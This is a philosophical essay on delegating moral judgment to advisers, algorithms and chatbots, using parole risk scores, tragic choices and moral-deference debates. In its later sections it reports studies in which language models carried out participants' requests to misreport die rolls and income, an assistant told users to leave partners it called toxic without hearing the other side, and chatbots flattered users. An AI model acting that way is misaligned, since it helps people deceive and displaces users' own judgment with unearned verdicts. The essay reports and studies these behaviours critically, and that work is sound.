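The exception protects people's control over their own lives. It may well cover Sartre's student, who has to decide what kind of son and patriot to be, but it does not cover a parole board member, who is deciding about a prisoner's life. If she insists on reaching her own conclusion when she knows that her colleague would more often get it right, she is putting her independence before the prisoner's freedom. Her autonomy is therefore not a reason for her to decide the case herself, though there may be other reasons why a person ought to decide it.

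A risk score still has trouble passing Raz's main test. Following the score has to help the board act on all the reasons that apply to its decision, including what the prisoner has done to change and how much punishment he deserved. TIGER estimates only the chance of reoffending. Its accuracy may be a good reason to accept its forecast, but the board needs another reason to accept a verdict based on the forecast alone. The farmers' arbitrator, by contrast, could consider everything the farmers thought relevant.

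### Torrecilla Pinero's five axioms

For Torrecilla Pinero, greater reliability would not help, because no optimised system could take over a moral judgment however well it performed. Torrecilla Pinero rests this conclusion on five axioms from the Western philosophical tradition. The manifesto behind the article, *Foundations for a Critique of Processual Reason* (2026), lists the philosophers from whom each comes. With the connecting steps filled in, the argument can be reconstructed like this:

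1. Persons and things differ in kind (Boethius, Aquinas).
2. Moral judgment takes practical wisdom, which no technical procedure can replace (Aristotle).
3. A person is an end in himself (Kant).
4. Responsibility is part of what makes someone a moral subject (Emmanuel Lévinas, Hans Jonas).
5. Persons can initiate, which is to say that they can begin something new (Hannah Arendt).
6. An optimised system is a thing that follows a technical procedure, so it cannot judge (from 1 and 2).
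7. A person who lets such a system settle a moral question gives up the responsibility and the initiative that would have made him its judge (from 4 and 5).
8. So when someone delegates a moral judgment to a system, nobody judges. In the article's words, delegation "dissolves the very subject who judges".

The article accepts assistance from algorithms, which it says can legitimately expand human deliberation. Its two test cases are risk scores in criminal justice and AI-steered decisions about healthcare coverage.

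The argument as reconstructed here does not depend on Axiom 3, which mainly concerns how we should treat the person whose case is being judged, and so whether delegation wrongs him. Axioms 1 and 2 rule out a machine as judge, which Sparks would dispute, but not a wise human deputy such as the farmers' arbitrator. Torrecilla Pinero needs step 7 to show that the delegator loses something that nobody can take over for him, and most of the support for that step has to come from the axiom about responsibility.

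According to the manifesto, the impossibility of delegating moral decisions is one of eight theorems that follow from the axioms "with logical necessity". But the axiom about responsibility seems to support a different claim, that whoever judges is responsible for the judgment. If machines cannot be responsible, they cannot judge, which is step 6 again. Torrecilla Pinero would need the converse, that whoever is responsible for a decision must have made it, to show that responsible people cannot hand a decision over. This is false. Suppose a ship's captain is asleep when the officer of the watch steers onto a reef. The navy may well hold the captain responsible, but the officer chose the course. A minister may have to resign over a decision that a civil servant made in his name and that he never saw. English law on non-delegable duties depends on the same separation between being responsible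 and deciding, since a council can be liable for how a contractor did the work.

A defender of the argument could answer that the captain did judge when he trusted the officer with the watch. But that was a judgment about the officer, and the captain could have made it correctly and still lost the ship.

A better answer is that axiom 4 is about taking responsibility, which is something a person does, and not merely about being liable to blame. Taking responsibility for a verdict involves asking whether it is right, and a board member who signs whatever the model proposes doesn't ask. On this reading, step 7 is true, but only by the definition of delegation. People who favour delegation already accept that the member has not judged, but they deny that she needed to.

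The claim that delegation dissolves the judging subject makes more sense as a prediction about habits. A member who signs one proposal without reading it is still a moral subject, since she can regret it and read the next one. But if she does this for ten years, she may lose the ability to judge proposals herself. Danaher, who is much friendlier to delegation, also worries that people's moral "muscles" may atrophy. This reading also fits Torrecilla Pinero's article, which describes education as the decisive place where societies either form people who can judge or produce specialised agents to suit their systems. Whether delegation has this effect is an empirical question, and the answer may depend on how much people delegate.

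### Either I judged, or nobody did

When a delegate cannot judge, Sartre's argument and Torrecilla Pinero's can be combined into a dilemma. If I act on the delegate's verdict, either I judged when I chose which delegate to follow, and so did not hand over my judgment, or nobody judged. The dilemma applies to a risk model, which on most accounts cannot judge. It does not apply to the farmers' arbitrator, who judged although neither farmer did.

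Choosing a delegate involves a judgment, but usually not about the individual cases the delegate will decide. Suppose a hospital's managers judge that a system is good enough to decide which patients get intensive care, and install it. When the system denies Mrs Jones a bed the following winter, the managers have not judged that she should go without one, because they have never heard of her. Nobody has judged her case, unless the partial judgments of designers, managers and staff can add up to one judgment, as people sometimes say a jury's do.

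Hospitals and parole boards can always name someone who is formally responsible for such decisions. The paper *the decision no one authored* argues that this closes only one kind of gap, because the person named may never have exercised any judgment about the values built into the decision. Holding that person responsible then looks like scapegoating. On this account, the missing element is an act of judgment, so it would still be missing if machines turned out to have minds. Better systems make the problem worse, because a good record makes it rational to defer, and people stop checking when checking still matters.

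Someone who thinks reaching a moral verdict is like paying a bill will accept that nobody judged Mrs Jones's case, but see no harm in that as long as the beds go to the right patients. One objection is that when the beds go to the wrong patients, there may be nobody to hold responsible.

### Harms that nobody answers for

The philosopher Andreas Matthias introduced the idea of a responsibility gap in 2004. As Danaher explains, we ordinarily trace a machine's failures to its designer, owner or operator, because they control how it works. Matthias argued that this stops being fair when a machine learns from experience and behaves in ways that nobody programmed. He thought we could either use such machines and accept that they will do things for which no one can be held responsible, or do without them.

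Sparrow applied the idea to autonomous weapons in 2007. Suppose such a weapon kills soldiers who are surrendering. It seems unfair to blame its programmers if they warned the army that it would sometimes choose its own targets, or to blame the commander who sent it into battle but could not predict or control this choice. Blaming the weapon makes little sense, because nothing we did to it would count as punishment. Sparrow thought fighting a just war requires someone to be responsible for such deaths, and concluded that using these weapons would be wrong.

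Other philosophers doubt that responsibility gaps exist. According to Danaher, Daniel Tigard thinks the worry is confused. If we can trace the harm to a person, someone is responsible; otherwise, nobody is a proper target for blame and we should stop looking for one. Another reply is that people can be responsible for the machines they supervise, as they are for trained animals or subordinates. Oimann and Tollon, in *Responsibility Gaps and Technology*, suggest that much of the debate repeats an older one about how much reactive attitudes, such as resentment and guilt, matter to responsibility. Tigard's reply will not satisfy people who think that a victim can be right to resent what happened even before anyone knows whom to resent.

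A European Commission report on driverless cars, which Danaher summarises, distinguishes several problems that may follow a crash. There may be nobody to explain publicly what happened, nobody to blame, or nobody to pay. An insurance fund could pay without anyone taking the blame.

Louisiana's use of TIGER does not create the kind of responsibility gap Matthias describes, because the legislature decided what a moderate score would mean for a prisoner, and we know who is responsible if that rule is unjust. The objection that nobody considered Alexander's case is separate.

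### Should machines make tragic choices?

Danaher accepts that responsibility gaps can exist and argues that some are welcome. His argument concerns tragic choices, in which someone must sacrifice one moral obligation or value to another and no decision can cancel the one she sacrifices. The standard example is a doctor with more patients than ventilators early in the COVID-19 pandemic.

Danaher explains why such choices are painful by drawing on the philosopher Bernard Williams, who thought that moral conflicts resemble conflicts between desires. A man who believes he married on a Friday drops that belief when he learns it was a Saturday. But if he wants to spend the same summer in both Aruba and New York, and chooses Aruba, he may go on wishing he had seen New York. Similarly, the doctor who saves one patient still feels that they failed the other.

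According to Danaher, people cope with tragic choices in three ways. They may persuade themselves that there was no real conflict, make the choice and live with it, or delegate it. Delegating to another person can just move the distress to that person, as when Facebook employs moderators to look at traumatic material so that its users don't have to. A machine would feel no distress, but Danaher thinks that delegating to one relieves people only if nobody traces its choice back to them, which means leaving the responsibility gap open.

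He limits this proposal to choices that really are tragic and to systems that are reliable and take account of the competing values. He wants open discussion before anyone delegates, and suggests insurance funds to compensate people who are harmed. He also takes seriously the worry that organisations will use algorithms to disguise their own responsibility, as critics say Facebook did when it blamed a complex system for anti-Semitic categories in its advertising.

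The philosopher Ezio Di Nucci denies that delegating reduces responsibility at all. In Danaher's version of Di Nucci's example, a hospital's managers let a machine allocate resources, and something goes wrong. The managers would have been responsible if they had allocated the resources themselves, and Di Nucci sees no reason why using a machine should excuse them. Danaher replies that a decision to delegate can be blameless even if the choice that follows is not. He adds that people who face a tragic choice often should not be held responsible for its outcome in the first place.

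That last point may be right, but then it is unclear why we need the machine. If a doctor with one ventilator and two patients deserves no blame for letting one of them die, we can stop blaming her. Danaher answers that our habits of blame are hard to change and that machines might break them. Another difficulty is that, if Williams is right, the obligation the doctor could not meet remains after the choice, and using a machine would leave nobody to acknowledge it. Danaher treats the doctor's guilt mainly as a burden. Gaita, who took the Dutchwoman's remorse to be lucid, would see that guilt differently.

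Some parole decisions may be tragic in Danaher's sense. But delegating them to an algorithm would relieve the board, and a prisoner who was turned down would have nobody to ask for reasons. Danaher concedes that an algorithm can make a tragic choice harder to ignore, because its designers may have to state exactly how much of one kind of fairness they will give up for another. He replies that designers can also build systems that hide these trade-offs. Such a system might ease a doctor's distress, but it would suit a parole board poorly, because the board ought to be able to tell a prisoner why he is staying in prison.

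### The die-roll experiments

Psychologists can test whether people behave worse when they delegate. In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) used a task in which people see a die roll and report the number. Participants earned from one US cent for reporting a one to six cents for reporting a six. Each of the 597 participants in the first study saw the same ten rolls, which added up to 35, so an honest person earned 35 cents and someone who reported ten sixes earned 60.

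One group reported the rolls themselves. The others had to delegate the reporting to a simple program, and the researchers varied how they instructed it:

| Who reported, and on what instructions | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| The participants themselves | about 95% |
| A program, after participants wrote a rule for each number on the die | about 75% |
| A program, after participants chose one of three sets of example reports to train it | about 50% |
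| A program, after participants set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | about 15% |

In a second study, 801 participants could choose whether to delegate. About half did, and their honesty rates were almost the same.

The figure for the dial needs some care because Köbis and colleagues counted participants as honest only if they chose the most accurate of its seven settings. Someone who moved the dial one notch from there counted as a partial cheat. The main findings held, however, when the researchers used the reported numbers instead of these categories, and when they changed the labels on the dial.

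The researchers had expected vague instructions to encourage cheating. People who lie usually have to see themselves as liars, but someone who sets a dial can avoid spelling out the lie. They had not expected honesty to drop from 95% to 75% among people who wrote rules. A participant who instructs a program to report a six whenever the die shows a three has stated the lie exactly. Deniability cannot easily explain the increase in cheating here, so something about delegation itself may have made cheating easier.

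The experiments do not establish that the participants felt less responsible. The researchers asked people how guilty they felt about their bonus and how responsible they felt for their choices, and found no clear pattern in the answers. Some who chose profit may have felt fully responsible for it. Others may have thought that the dial was part of a game and that choosing profit was legitimate.

The dial also illustrates the dilemma about who judged. Once a participant had set it, the program calculated a target total, then raised or lowered randomly chosen rolls until they added up to it. Suppose it changed the fourth roll from a one to a five. The participant wanted more money than the honest total would earn and is responsible for getting it, but nobody decided to lie about the fourth roll. Legislators who tell officials to minimise reoffending, and leave a model to determine which prisoners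 this keeps in prison, are in a similar position, although they are not cheating or profiting.

Machines may not be the main cause of the effect. In a later die-roll study, participants wrote instructions in ordinary language for a human agent and for a language model, and there was no evidence that they asked the model to cheat more. In a similar experiment on tax, participants intended the model to declare 83% of their income and the human agent to declare 85%. In an earlier experiment by Hamman and colleagues, participants could choose a human agent to share out money for them, and they tended to choose whichever agent would give away the least. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma*, however, reports that delegation made people less selfish in a game where everyone risks losing money unless the group contributes enough.

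Human and machine agents differed much more in how they responded to dishonest instructions. When participants asked for as much cheating as possible, human agents complied in roughly 25% to 40% of cases. Many refused, as the rabbis of the Talmud thought a messenger should, even though they lost money by refusing. The language models complied in about 60% of cases in the tax experiment and 95% in the die-roll experiment. These models date from 2023 and 2024, and they complied much less often when an explicit ban on misreporting was added to the end of the participant's instructions.

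## Is it wrong to take moral conclusions on trust?

Most of the participants who cheated in the die-roll experiments presumably knew what honesty required. Someone who doesn't know what is right can also delegate the judgment, by asking a reliable person and believing the answer. People do this every day on other subjects. A patient who takes a drug because her doctor says it is safe has not read the trials, and nobody thinks less of her. *Moral Testimony and Moral Epistemology* (2009), by the philosopher Alison Hills, describes a moral case. Eleanor has always enjoyed meat but has begun to have moral doubts about it. Instead of thinking them through, she asks a friend she knows to be reliable, and believes that eating meat is wrong only because the friend says so. Many people find Eleanor's behaviour odd.

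It is less clear how serious the oddity is. According to *A plea for moral deference*, philosophers have called moral deference "unacceptable", "off-putting" and "fishy". These complaints differ because we ought to give up a practice that is unacceptable but might have to live with one that is fishy.

### Deferring about facts and about values

Eleanor's friend might know facts that Eleanor does not, such as how much cattle suffer or whether one person's abstaining affects the market. If Eleanor takes her friend's word on these, she is relying on an expert about facts, and hardly anyone objects. Howell (2012), in *Google Morals, Virtue, and the Asymmetry of Deference*, calls this empirical moral deference. The philosopher Sarah McGrath uses the term "pure moral deference" for the case in which Eleanor does not need her friend for the facts but takes the moral conclusion itself on trust.

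Some of the purer cases seem worse than others. Suppose a man's parents ask him whether they were good parents, and they were not. He believes that he should not lie and that he should honour his parents, so he asks a priest which should take priority. Howell calls the priest a sort of "moral calculator", working with values the man already has. Howell finds it more troubling when someone goes to a priest to acquire a new value.

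A parole board member who accepts a risk score as a forecast is deferring on a question of fact. She defers on a moral question if she and a colleague have read the same file and she accepts, solely on the colleague's word, that the prisoner should stay in prison.

What Hills calls taking advice is assistance, and the critics of deference have nothing against it.

### What Eleanor cannot do

According to Hills, Eleanor may now know that eating meat is wrong, but she does not understand why. Hills treats this understanding as a set of abilities. Suppose that eating meat is wrong because animals suffer greatly for the sake of a small human pleasure. Someone who understood this could normally:

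1. follow another person's explanation of why eating meat is wrong;
2. explain it in her own words;
3. infer from the facts about suffering that eating meat is wrong;
4. draw a similar conclusion about a similar case, such as wearing fur;
5. supply the explanation, given only that eating meat is wrong;
6. supply the similar explanation, given only that wearing fur is wrong.

Eleanor may be able to do the first of these but none of the others. If someone asks her about fur, she will have to phone her friend again. Hills and McGrath also think her behaviour earns less moral credit, because she does not grasp the reasons that make it right. Hills concludes that we have "strong reasons neither to trust moral testimony nor to defer to moral experts".

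These abilities matter a good deal on a parole board. A member who votes to refuse parole on a colleague's word cannot explain the refusal to the prisoner, and she will not know how to decide the next similar case if the colleague is away.

But the friend could have told Eleanor the reason as well as the conclusion. *In defense of moral testimony* (Sliwa 2012) points out that if I tell you that something you are about to do is wrong because it is cruel, you can learn from me both that it is wrong and that its cruelty is the reason. Hills can answer that you can hear a reason without seeing how it supports the conclusion, just as a student can memorise the events that led to the fall of Constantinople without understanding why the city fell.

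Even if Hills is right about this, it does not follow that Eleanor should ignore her friend. *Testimony and Moral Understanding* (2013) grants that testimony gives knowledge at best, but argues that this makes it less than ideal, not bad. Ignoring a reliable friend would not give Eleanor understanding. She could believe the friend, stop eating meat, and keep thinking about why eating meat is wrong. The objection is stronger if people tend to stop thinking once they have an answer, but whether they do is a question for psychologists.

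### Google Morals

Howell imagines an app that answers moral questions as reliably as a map app gives directions. He thinks something would be wrong with relying on it, and that the user's lack of understanding is only part of the problem.

One of his characters, Urkel, has an excellent grasp of moral theory but no moral intuitions. He asks the app whether causing unnecessary pain is bad, and whether one should hang an innocent man to prevent a riot. He can derive and explain everything else from the answers, so he does well on Hills's list, yet he seems badly deficient. Another character, Ursula, is poor at explaining herself and leaves the theory to others, but she reliably does the right thing and has the right feelings about it, and most of us would rather have her as a neighbour.

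Howell's explanation is that good people have virtues, in which beliefs, feelings and motives support one another. A generous person believes that she should give, wants to, and does not resent it afterwards. If someone gets the belief from an app, the feelings and motives may not come with it. Howell compares this to accepting on good authority that *Aida* is a great opera but having no wish to hear it. That is not very bad, but it is worse to accept on good authority that suffering matters and still not care about it.

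This account also covers a case in which nobody else is involved. If a man with amnesia finds a note in his own handwriting that gives his wife's name, he should believe it. But if he has forgotten his values and finds a note saying that abortion is wrong, it seems strange for him to adopt that view because of the note alone. He has no special reason to distrust his former self, so distrust cannot explain why this seems strange.

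Howell criticizes the person who defers rather than the act of deferring. If someone has to ask whether suffering is bad, something was already wrong with her. Young children have to defer, sociopaths often should, and Howell allows that ordinary adults may almost always do better to defer when finding out for themselves would be demanding.

He also says only that deference doesn't guarantee the right feelings, so his claim allows that they may follow later. Sometimes a person needs help because of her feelings. A board member who knows she has little sympathy for drug offenders, and so follows a fairer colleague in those cases, is correcting a fault in her character, and doing so takes some humility, which is also a virtue.

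### How to recognise a reliable judge

Sparrow and Møller's dispute about moral authority depended on whether anyone could check a moral adviser's record without relying on somebody's moral judgment. McGrath thinks nobody could. We can compare a forecaster's predictions with the weather, but we have to answer hard moral questions ourselves to find out whether someone else answers them correctly.

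Sliwa replies that this argument proves too much. If Eleanor has no independent check on her friend, she has none on herself either, so the argument gives her no reason to prefer her own opinion. We also have no independent check on eyesight, since we can only test other people's by using our own or somebody else's. In Sliwa's view, Eleanor needs only a reason to think that her friend is reliable on the question at hand. Howell adds that she could test the friend on questions where she is confident of the answer, and then defer on others.

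Sliwa still thinks that Eleanor made a mistake. Thoughtful and well-informed people disagree about meat, and if Eleanor had asked a different, equally sensible friend, she would have formed the opposite belief. Similarly, if one distinguished expert calls a Monet genuine and another calls it a fake, the owner cannot settle the matter by picking one of them.

This is a large restriction, and it comes from a defender of deference. It leaves the most room for deference when people agree on a standard but some are better at seeing where it applies. Two board members may agree that remorse counts in a prisoner's favour, but one may be much better at recognising it. If they disagree about how much punishment a crime deserves, neither has an obvious reason to adopt the other's view.

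### The case for deferring

Sliwa thinks Eleanor is a misleading example, because ordinary people rely on others' moral judgment all the time. In one of her cases, Susan's friends have been playing pranks on a new girl at school and say they are only teasing. Susan suspects it is bullying but knows she is inclined to excuse her friends, so she asks someone else and accepts the answer. A person may also defer to someone who has had more practice. For example, white students who oppose racism may still want to ask a student from a minority group whether a joke was racist or merely in bad taste.

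Hills would call this advice if Susan then thought the answer over. Sliwa responds that it may be a mistake for Susan to do so, since the bias that made her ask could lead her to explain the answer away.

Sliwa then has to explain why some cases look so bad. Sam sees a child drowning, worries about his expensive suit, and phones a friend to ask whether he should jump in. Sliwa says we are disturbed that he needs to ask, but that phoning is the best thing he can do given that he does. In another of her cases, a daughter asks her mother about every hard decision so that she can blame her mother if it goes badly. Sliwa does not count this as a request for moral information, because the daughter is just trying to avoid responsibility.

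The philosopher David Enoch's "A Defense of Moral Deference" (2014) adds an argument about risk. Suppose that Susan gets yes-or-no questions of this kind right 70% of the time and her adviser gets them right 90% of the time, and that their mistakes are unrelated. In 100 such cases we should expect the following:

| | Adviser right | Adviser wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Susan right** | 63 | 7 |
| **Susan wrong** | 27 | 3 |

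Susan goes wrong in 30 cases if she always follows her own view and in 10 if she always defers to her adviser, so refusing to defer triples her chance of wronging someone. They disagree in 34 cases, and the adviser is right in 27 of those, or about 79%.

This calculation resembles the one that supports Raz's view of authority, but Enoch is interested in who bears the risk. If Susan insists on working out the answer herself because she values her own moral understanding, the new girl suffers from the extra mistakes. That looks self-indulgent. Neither Hills nor Howell has a good answer to this objection, but Howell doesn't need one because he agrees that Susan should usually defer.

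However, if Susan cannot tell whether her adviser is right 90% of the time or half the time, and thinks these equally likely, she should expect the adviser to be right 70% of the time and gains nothing by deferring. The argument also relies on accuracy rates, which don't measure how serious each mistake is. A board member who wrongly keeps 30 prisoners in for an extra month each adds 30 months of imprisonment in total. A more accurate adviser who makes only 10 mistakes, each keeping a prisoner in for an extra year, adds 120 months.

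### Wrong, or only second best?

The critics do not show that taking a moral conclusion on trust is impossible. Eleanor forms a moral belief and acts on it, and Howell notes that few people in the debate deny that she could gain knowledge this way. A supporter of the constitutive claim could insist that Eleanor has not made a moral judgment, but her friend made one, as the farmers' arbitrator did.

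The critics also do not show that deferring to others on moral questions is always wrong. It is wrong when the person has no good reason to trust that source on that question, or defers to escape blame. It may also be wrong for someone whose job is to give reasons. In other cases, the critics show that deferring is second best, because it would have been better to see the answer for oneself. Sometimes a person ought to do what is second best, as when a poor swimmer calls for help instead of jumping in.

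All of this assumes that people who defer pay some attention to whether the source is any good, but the evidence suggests that they may not when the source is a machine.

### When people follow a chatbot

*People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly* (Landes, Francis and Everett, 2026) reports three experiments in which adults in the UK judged everyday conflicts between self-interest and consideration for others. In one conflict, someone agrees to sell an old laptop to an uncle for $200 and then finds that it would fetch $300 online. Participants said what should be done by moving a slider along a 100-point scale from the selfish option to the altruistic one.

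In the first study, 189 people read four sentences of advice about each of six dilemmas. OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote all the advice, but the researchers told some participants that it came from Frederick Shields, a philosophy PhD. Those who read selfish advice gave answers about 13 to 15 points more selfish than those who read altruistic advice. Thinking the adviser was Shields rather than ChatGPT made no detectable difference to participants' answers, although they rated Shields as more reliable.

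The second study tested whether an adviser's record matters. Each of the 490 participants answered a dilemma, asked an "AdviceAI" some questions, and then answered the dilemma again after reading its advice. For half of them, the researchers had instructed the model to give useless answers to their questions. When one participant asked about teammates who weren't doing their share of a group project, it recommended daily interpretive dance and at least three varieties of potted plant. Participants recognised the bad advice and rated it poorly. Yet when the same system then gave a sensible-looking recommendation about the dilemma, they moved towards it about as much as people who had seen only good advice. Across all conditions, answers shifted by 18.5 points on average.

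This is hard to justify as deference. Sliwa and Enoch defend trusting a source that one has reason to think reliable, but these participants had just seen strong evidence that their source was unreliable. They might still have been responding to good reasons in the final piece of advice, since even an unreliable source can give good reasons.

In the third study, all 663 participants received a selfish recommendation, but the researchers varied the reasons given for it. One group got plausible reasons, another got no reasons, only a restatement of the dilemma, and a third got absurd reasons, such as that laptops are known to become sentient and might feel underappreciated at $200. The plausible reasons were no more persuasive than none. With no reasons, answers moved about 7 points towards selfishness, and with absurd ones they moved about 7 points away from it. Landes and colleagues conclude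 that people follow a recommendation if it seems good enough, and check it only for obvious signs of nonsense.

Alternatively, some participants may have thought again and supplied the reason themselves, since anyone who reads a restatement of the dilemma can see that the main reason for selling the laptop online is the extra $100. But people who got the plausible reasons were more likely to say that the advice had raised points they had not considered, and it still persuaded them no better.

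The effects were also modest. After the advice, the average answer among participants given plausible reasons or no reasons was still on the altruistic side of the scale. The scenarios about the laptop and the uncle were hypothetical, and the researchers did not test whether the change lasted.

### How often people ask

People also consult chatbots about their own lives. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude, the assistant made by Anthropic, from 12 to 19 December 2025. A small model screened out conversations where the issue could hardly arise, such as purely technical ones, and a larger model graded the rest without any researcher reading them. One of the things it graded was "value judgment distortion potential", which arises when a user delegates moral judgments to the assistant. Anthropic published the rates:

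| Level | What the user does | Share of conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Mild | Occasionally asks for the assistant's opinion on values but keeps the final say | about 1 in 70 |
| Moderate | Regularly treats it as the arbiter of right and wrong ("tell me if I'm a good person") | about 1 in 210 |
| Severe | Systematically hands moral judgment over ("I only trust your ethical guidance") | about 1 in 2,100 |

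The mild cases are closer to assistance than to delegation. The other two levels together make up about one conversation in 190. That is rare, but it would mean more than 500,000 conversations a day out of the 100 million that Sharma and colleagues use as an illustration.

In the moderate and severe conversations, users nearly always asked for the verdict themselves, with questions such as "am I wrong", and seldom pushed back on the answer. Most often they wanted a judgment on someone in their lives. In some of the severe cases, the assistant called a user's partner toxic or narcissistic and told the user to leave, without hearing the partner's side.

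The researchers measured only the potential for harm. They found no case in this sample in which a user had clearly adopted a value judgment that was not really their own, but they could have detected one only if the user regretted it and said so in the same conversation. The grading is also rough. The model's grades were within one level of human graders' more than 95% of the time, but that is a loose standard on a four-level scale.

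It is also unclear how much of this is deference. Someone who asks "am I wrong?" after a quarrel may want agreement more than an answer, and chatbots are known to flatter. In a separate set of conversations that users chose to rate, those with moderate or severe potential got a higher share of approving ratings than average. They also became more common in that set between late 2024 and late 2025, though the researchers could not say why.

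### Losing the skill

The philosopher Shannon Vallor worries about what happens to people after years of taking moral conclusions on trust. As Landes, Voinea and Uszkai present her argument in *Rage Against the Authority Machines*, people become good at moral judgment by practising it often enough and under the right conditions. If a machine settles the questions that would have given them practice, the skill weakens. People who rely on satellite navigation lose some of their sense of direction in the same way, but they may get something more useful in exchange. Vallor thinks that nothing could make up for the loss of moral skill, because it is part of a good character, and that without it "we would be diminished as creatures".

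Vallor's prediction is plausible, but the evidence about navigation does not establish it. Nobody in the experiments on moral advice used a chatbot for long enough to lose a skill. Deference can also build skill. Sliwa describes a woman who cannot always tell when her emails are rude and trusts a friend's judgment of them. By doing so, she may gradually learn to recognize rudeness herself, as a junior doctor learns to read X-rays by accepting a senior colleague's readings.

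Landes, Voinea and Uszkai reply that a machine need not replace the practice. They compare telling someone that it is raining with pointing at the window. What they call an "authority machine" tells its users what to do, while an "inspiration machine" gets them to look for themselves, for example by asking why they might choose the vegan pizza over the steak. They favour a Socratic adviser, which would question people about their views instead of issuing verdicts, and would not need moral authority of its own.

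In the third laptop experiment, plausible reasons moved participants no more than a bare recommendation did, so building such an adviser to give reasons may not be enough to make people think. Landes, Voinea and Uszkai accept that an inspiration machine works only if its users think critically about what it produces. An adviser that asked questions and withheld its verdict would at least give them no answer to copy.

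Developers would have to want this, though, and users seem to like verdicts. Sharma and colleagues tested a preference model, which scores possible replies during a chatbot's training, on 360 prompts written to elicit replies that take over the user's judgment. Its developers had trained it to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies, but choosing the replies it scored highest did not much change how often such takeovers occurred. A company that wanted its assistant to teach moral judgment would have to train it for that purpose, and might lose some customers who only wanted to know whether they were in the right.

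## Can judging be reduced to optimising?

A company that trains a system has to give it an objective. If judging well just means scoring well on the right objective, a good enough system could judge, but if judging is something else, more data and computing power may never produce it. Parole is a good first example because a version of the board's decision can be written as a short calculation.

### The parole threshold

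Let p be the probability that a prisoner will reoffend if released. Let R be the cost of releasing someone who reoffends, and D the cost of detaining someone who would not have reoffended. Assume that correct decisions cost nothing. Releasing the prisoner then has an expected cost of pR, and refusing parole has an expected cost of (1 − p)D. Refusing is the cheaper decision when

pR > (1 − p)D, which is the same as p > D/(D + R).

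Suppose a board thinks a mistaken release is four times as bad as a mistaken refusal, so that R = 4 and D = 1. It should refuse parole when p is above 1/5, or 0.2. If it thinks the two mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is 0.5. A prisoner whose probability of reoffending is 0.3 falls between the two:

| Costs | Expected cost of release | Expected cost of refusal | Cheaper decision |
|---|---|---|---|
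| R = 4, D = 1 | 1.2 | 0.7 | Refuse |
| R = 1, D = 1 | 0.3 | 0.7 | Release |

The prisoner and the forecast are the same in both rows. If 100 such prisoners come before the first board, it keeps all of them in prison, although 70 would not have reoffended.

William Blackstone, the eighteenth-century English jurist, wrote that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. A board that applied his ratio to parole, with D = 10 and R = 1, would refuse only prisoners whose probability of reoffending was above 10/11, or about 91%. Blackstone was writing about trials. A convicted prisoner may have a weaker claim to the benefit of the doubt than a defendant, and how much weaker is also a moral question.

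### Where the ratio comes from

Better records would improve the estimate of p, but they would not show how R compares with D. Economists can measure what a burglary costs the victim and what a year in prison costs the state, but somebody still has to decide how a year of the prisoner's life compares with a burglary.

The formula also gives every prisoner the same R and D, although one man might steal a bicycle and another might kill someone, and an extra year in prison is a greater loss to a sick man of seventy than to most people. A more detailed model could use different values for different prisoners, but its designers would then have more ratios to choose.

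They might try to learn the ratio from past decisions. If experienced board members released prisoners whose probability was below 0.4 and refused the rest, they acted as if R were 1.5 times D. But this ratio reflects only what those members were willing to accept. The computer scientist Stuart Russell has proposed a general version of the idea, in which machines start out uncertain about what people want and learn it by watching them. Sparks objects that people have often wanted terrible things, such as keeping others in subservient roles because of their race or sex. Even if a machine learned such a preference perfectly, that would not establish whether anyone should satisfy it.

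A more abstract defence of optimising is that any consistent pattern of verdicts maximises something. Researchers in reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to earn a numerical reward, often assume that a suitable reward can represent any goal. Sparks points out that if this is true, some such system should be able to make moral judgments. But even if a reward could describe good judgment, we could not learn from it how to judge well, because whoever wrote it down would already need to know which parole decisions are right, including in cases nobody has thought of.

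The calculation therefore still requires a moral judgment, most of which is made by whoever sets the costs. In Louisiana this was the legislature, though it never had to write down a ratio. If a moderate score on TIGER began at a probability of 0.25, for example, the formula would justify barring everyone above that line only if a mistaken release were at least three times as bad as a mistaken refusal. Legislators might hesitate to vote for that ratio if they saw it written down.

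### When neither option is better

On this formula, release and refusal are equally good at exactly one probability, and any change in p makes one of them better. The philosopher Ruth Chang denies that hard choices work this way. Her usual example, in "Hard Choices" (2017) and elsewhere, is a choice between two careers, such as law and philosophy. Someone may think hard about them and find neither better. If they were exactly equal, adding a few hundred dollars to one salary would make that career better, but it usually doesn't. Chang concludes that the careers are "on a par", which is a fourth relation besides better, worse and equal.

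A parole board member, for example, may compare a victim's fear with what remains of a prisoner's life and find neither release nor refusal better. If someone then corrects the estimate of p from 0.30 to 0.29, release becomes slightly safer, but she may still find neither option better.

Chang thinks that in such cases a person can commit to one option and so give herself a reason for it that she did not have before. A person who tosses a coin makes no such commitment. An optimised system can choose at random, but it would be treating the options as equal when they are not. Chang has therefore argued that AI systems should recognise such choices and leave them to people.

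The philosopher John Broome has developed the objection that "better" is a vague word, like "bald", so there is no fourth relation. Commitments are also difficult to use in public office. If each board member could settle a hard case by her own commitment, similar prisoners would get different answers on different days, which was the problem with applying Winch's view to officials. A board could instead commit as a body to a policy, such as taking more chances on prisoners who are old and sick, and keep to it. But that is much like choosing R and D. Chang's argument gives people a reason to make that choice, and a weaker reason to make a fresh one in every case.

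### Applying a rule takes judgment

Another argument that judging differs in kind from optimising concerns rules. In the *Critique of Pure Reason* (1781), Kant observed that we cannot learn from a rule alone which cases it covers. We could add a second rule about when to apply the first, but then we would have to know when to apply the second. Eventually someone has to recognise that a case falls under a rule without using another rule. Kant called this ability judgment and thought that people could practise it but not be taught it. A doctor or a judge may know all the rules and still misapply them.

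Under Hawaii's parole law, for example, the board may refuse parole to a low-risk prisoner if it has good cause. Officials could specify in guidance that serious misconduct is good cause. A board member would then have to decide whether a shouting match with a guard was serious, and more guidance would raise similar questions.

The regress does not show that only a mind can stop it. A computer can apply the rule "refuse if the score is above 20" without judgment, because nothing in the rule needs interpreting. But someone who replaces "good cause" with a number has changed the rule, and will need judgment to tell whether the number gives the right results.

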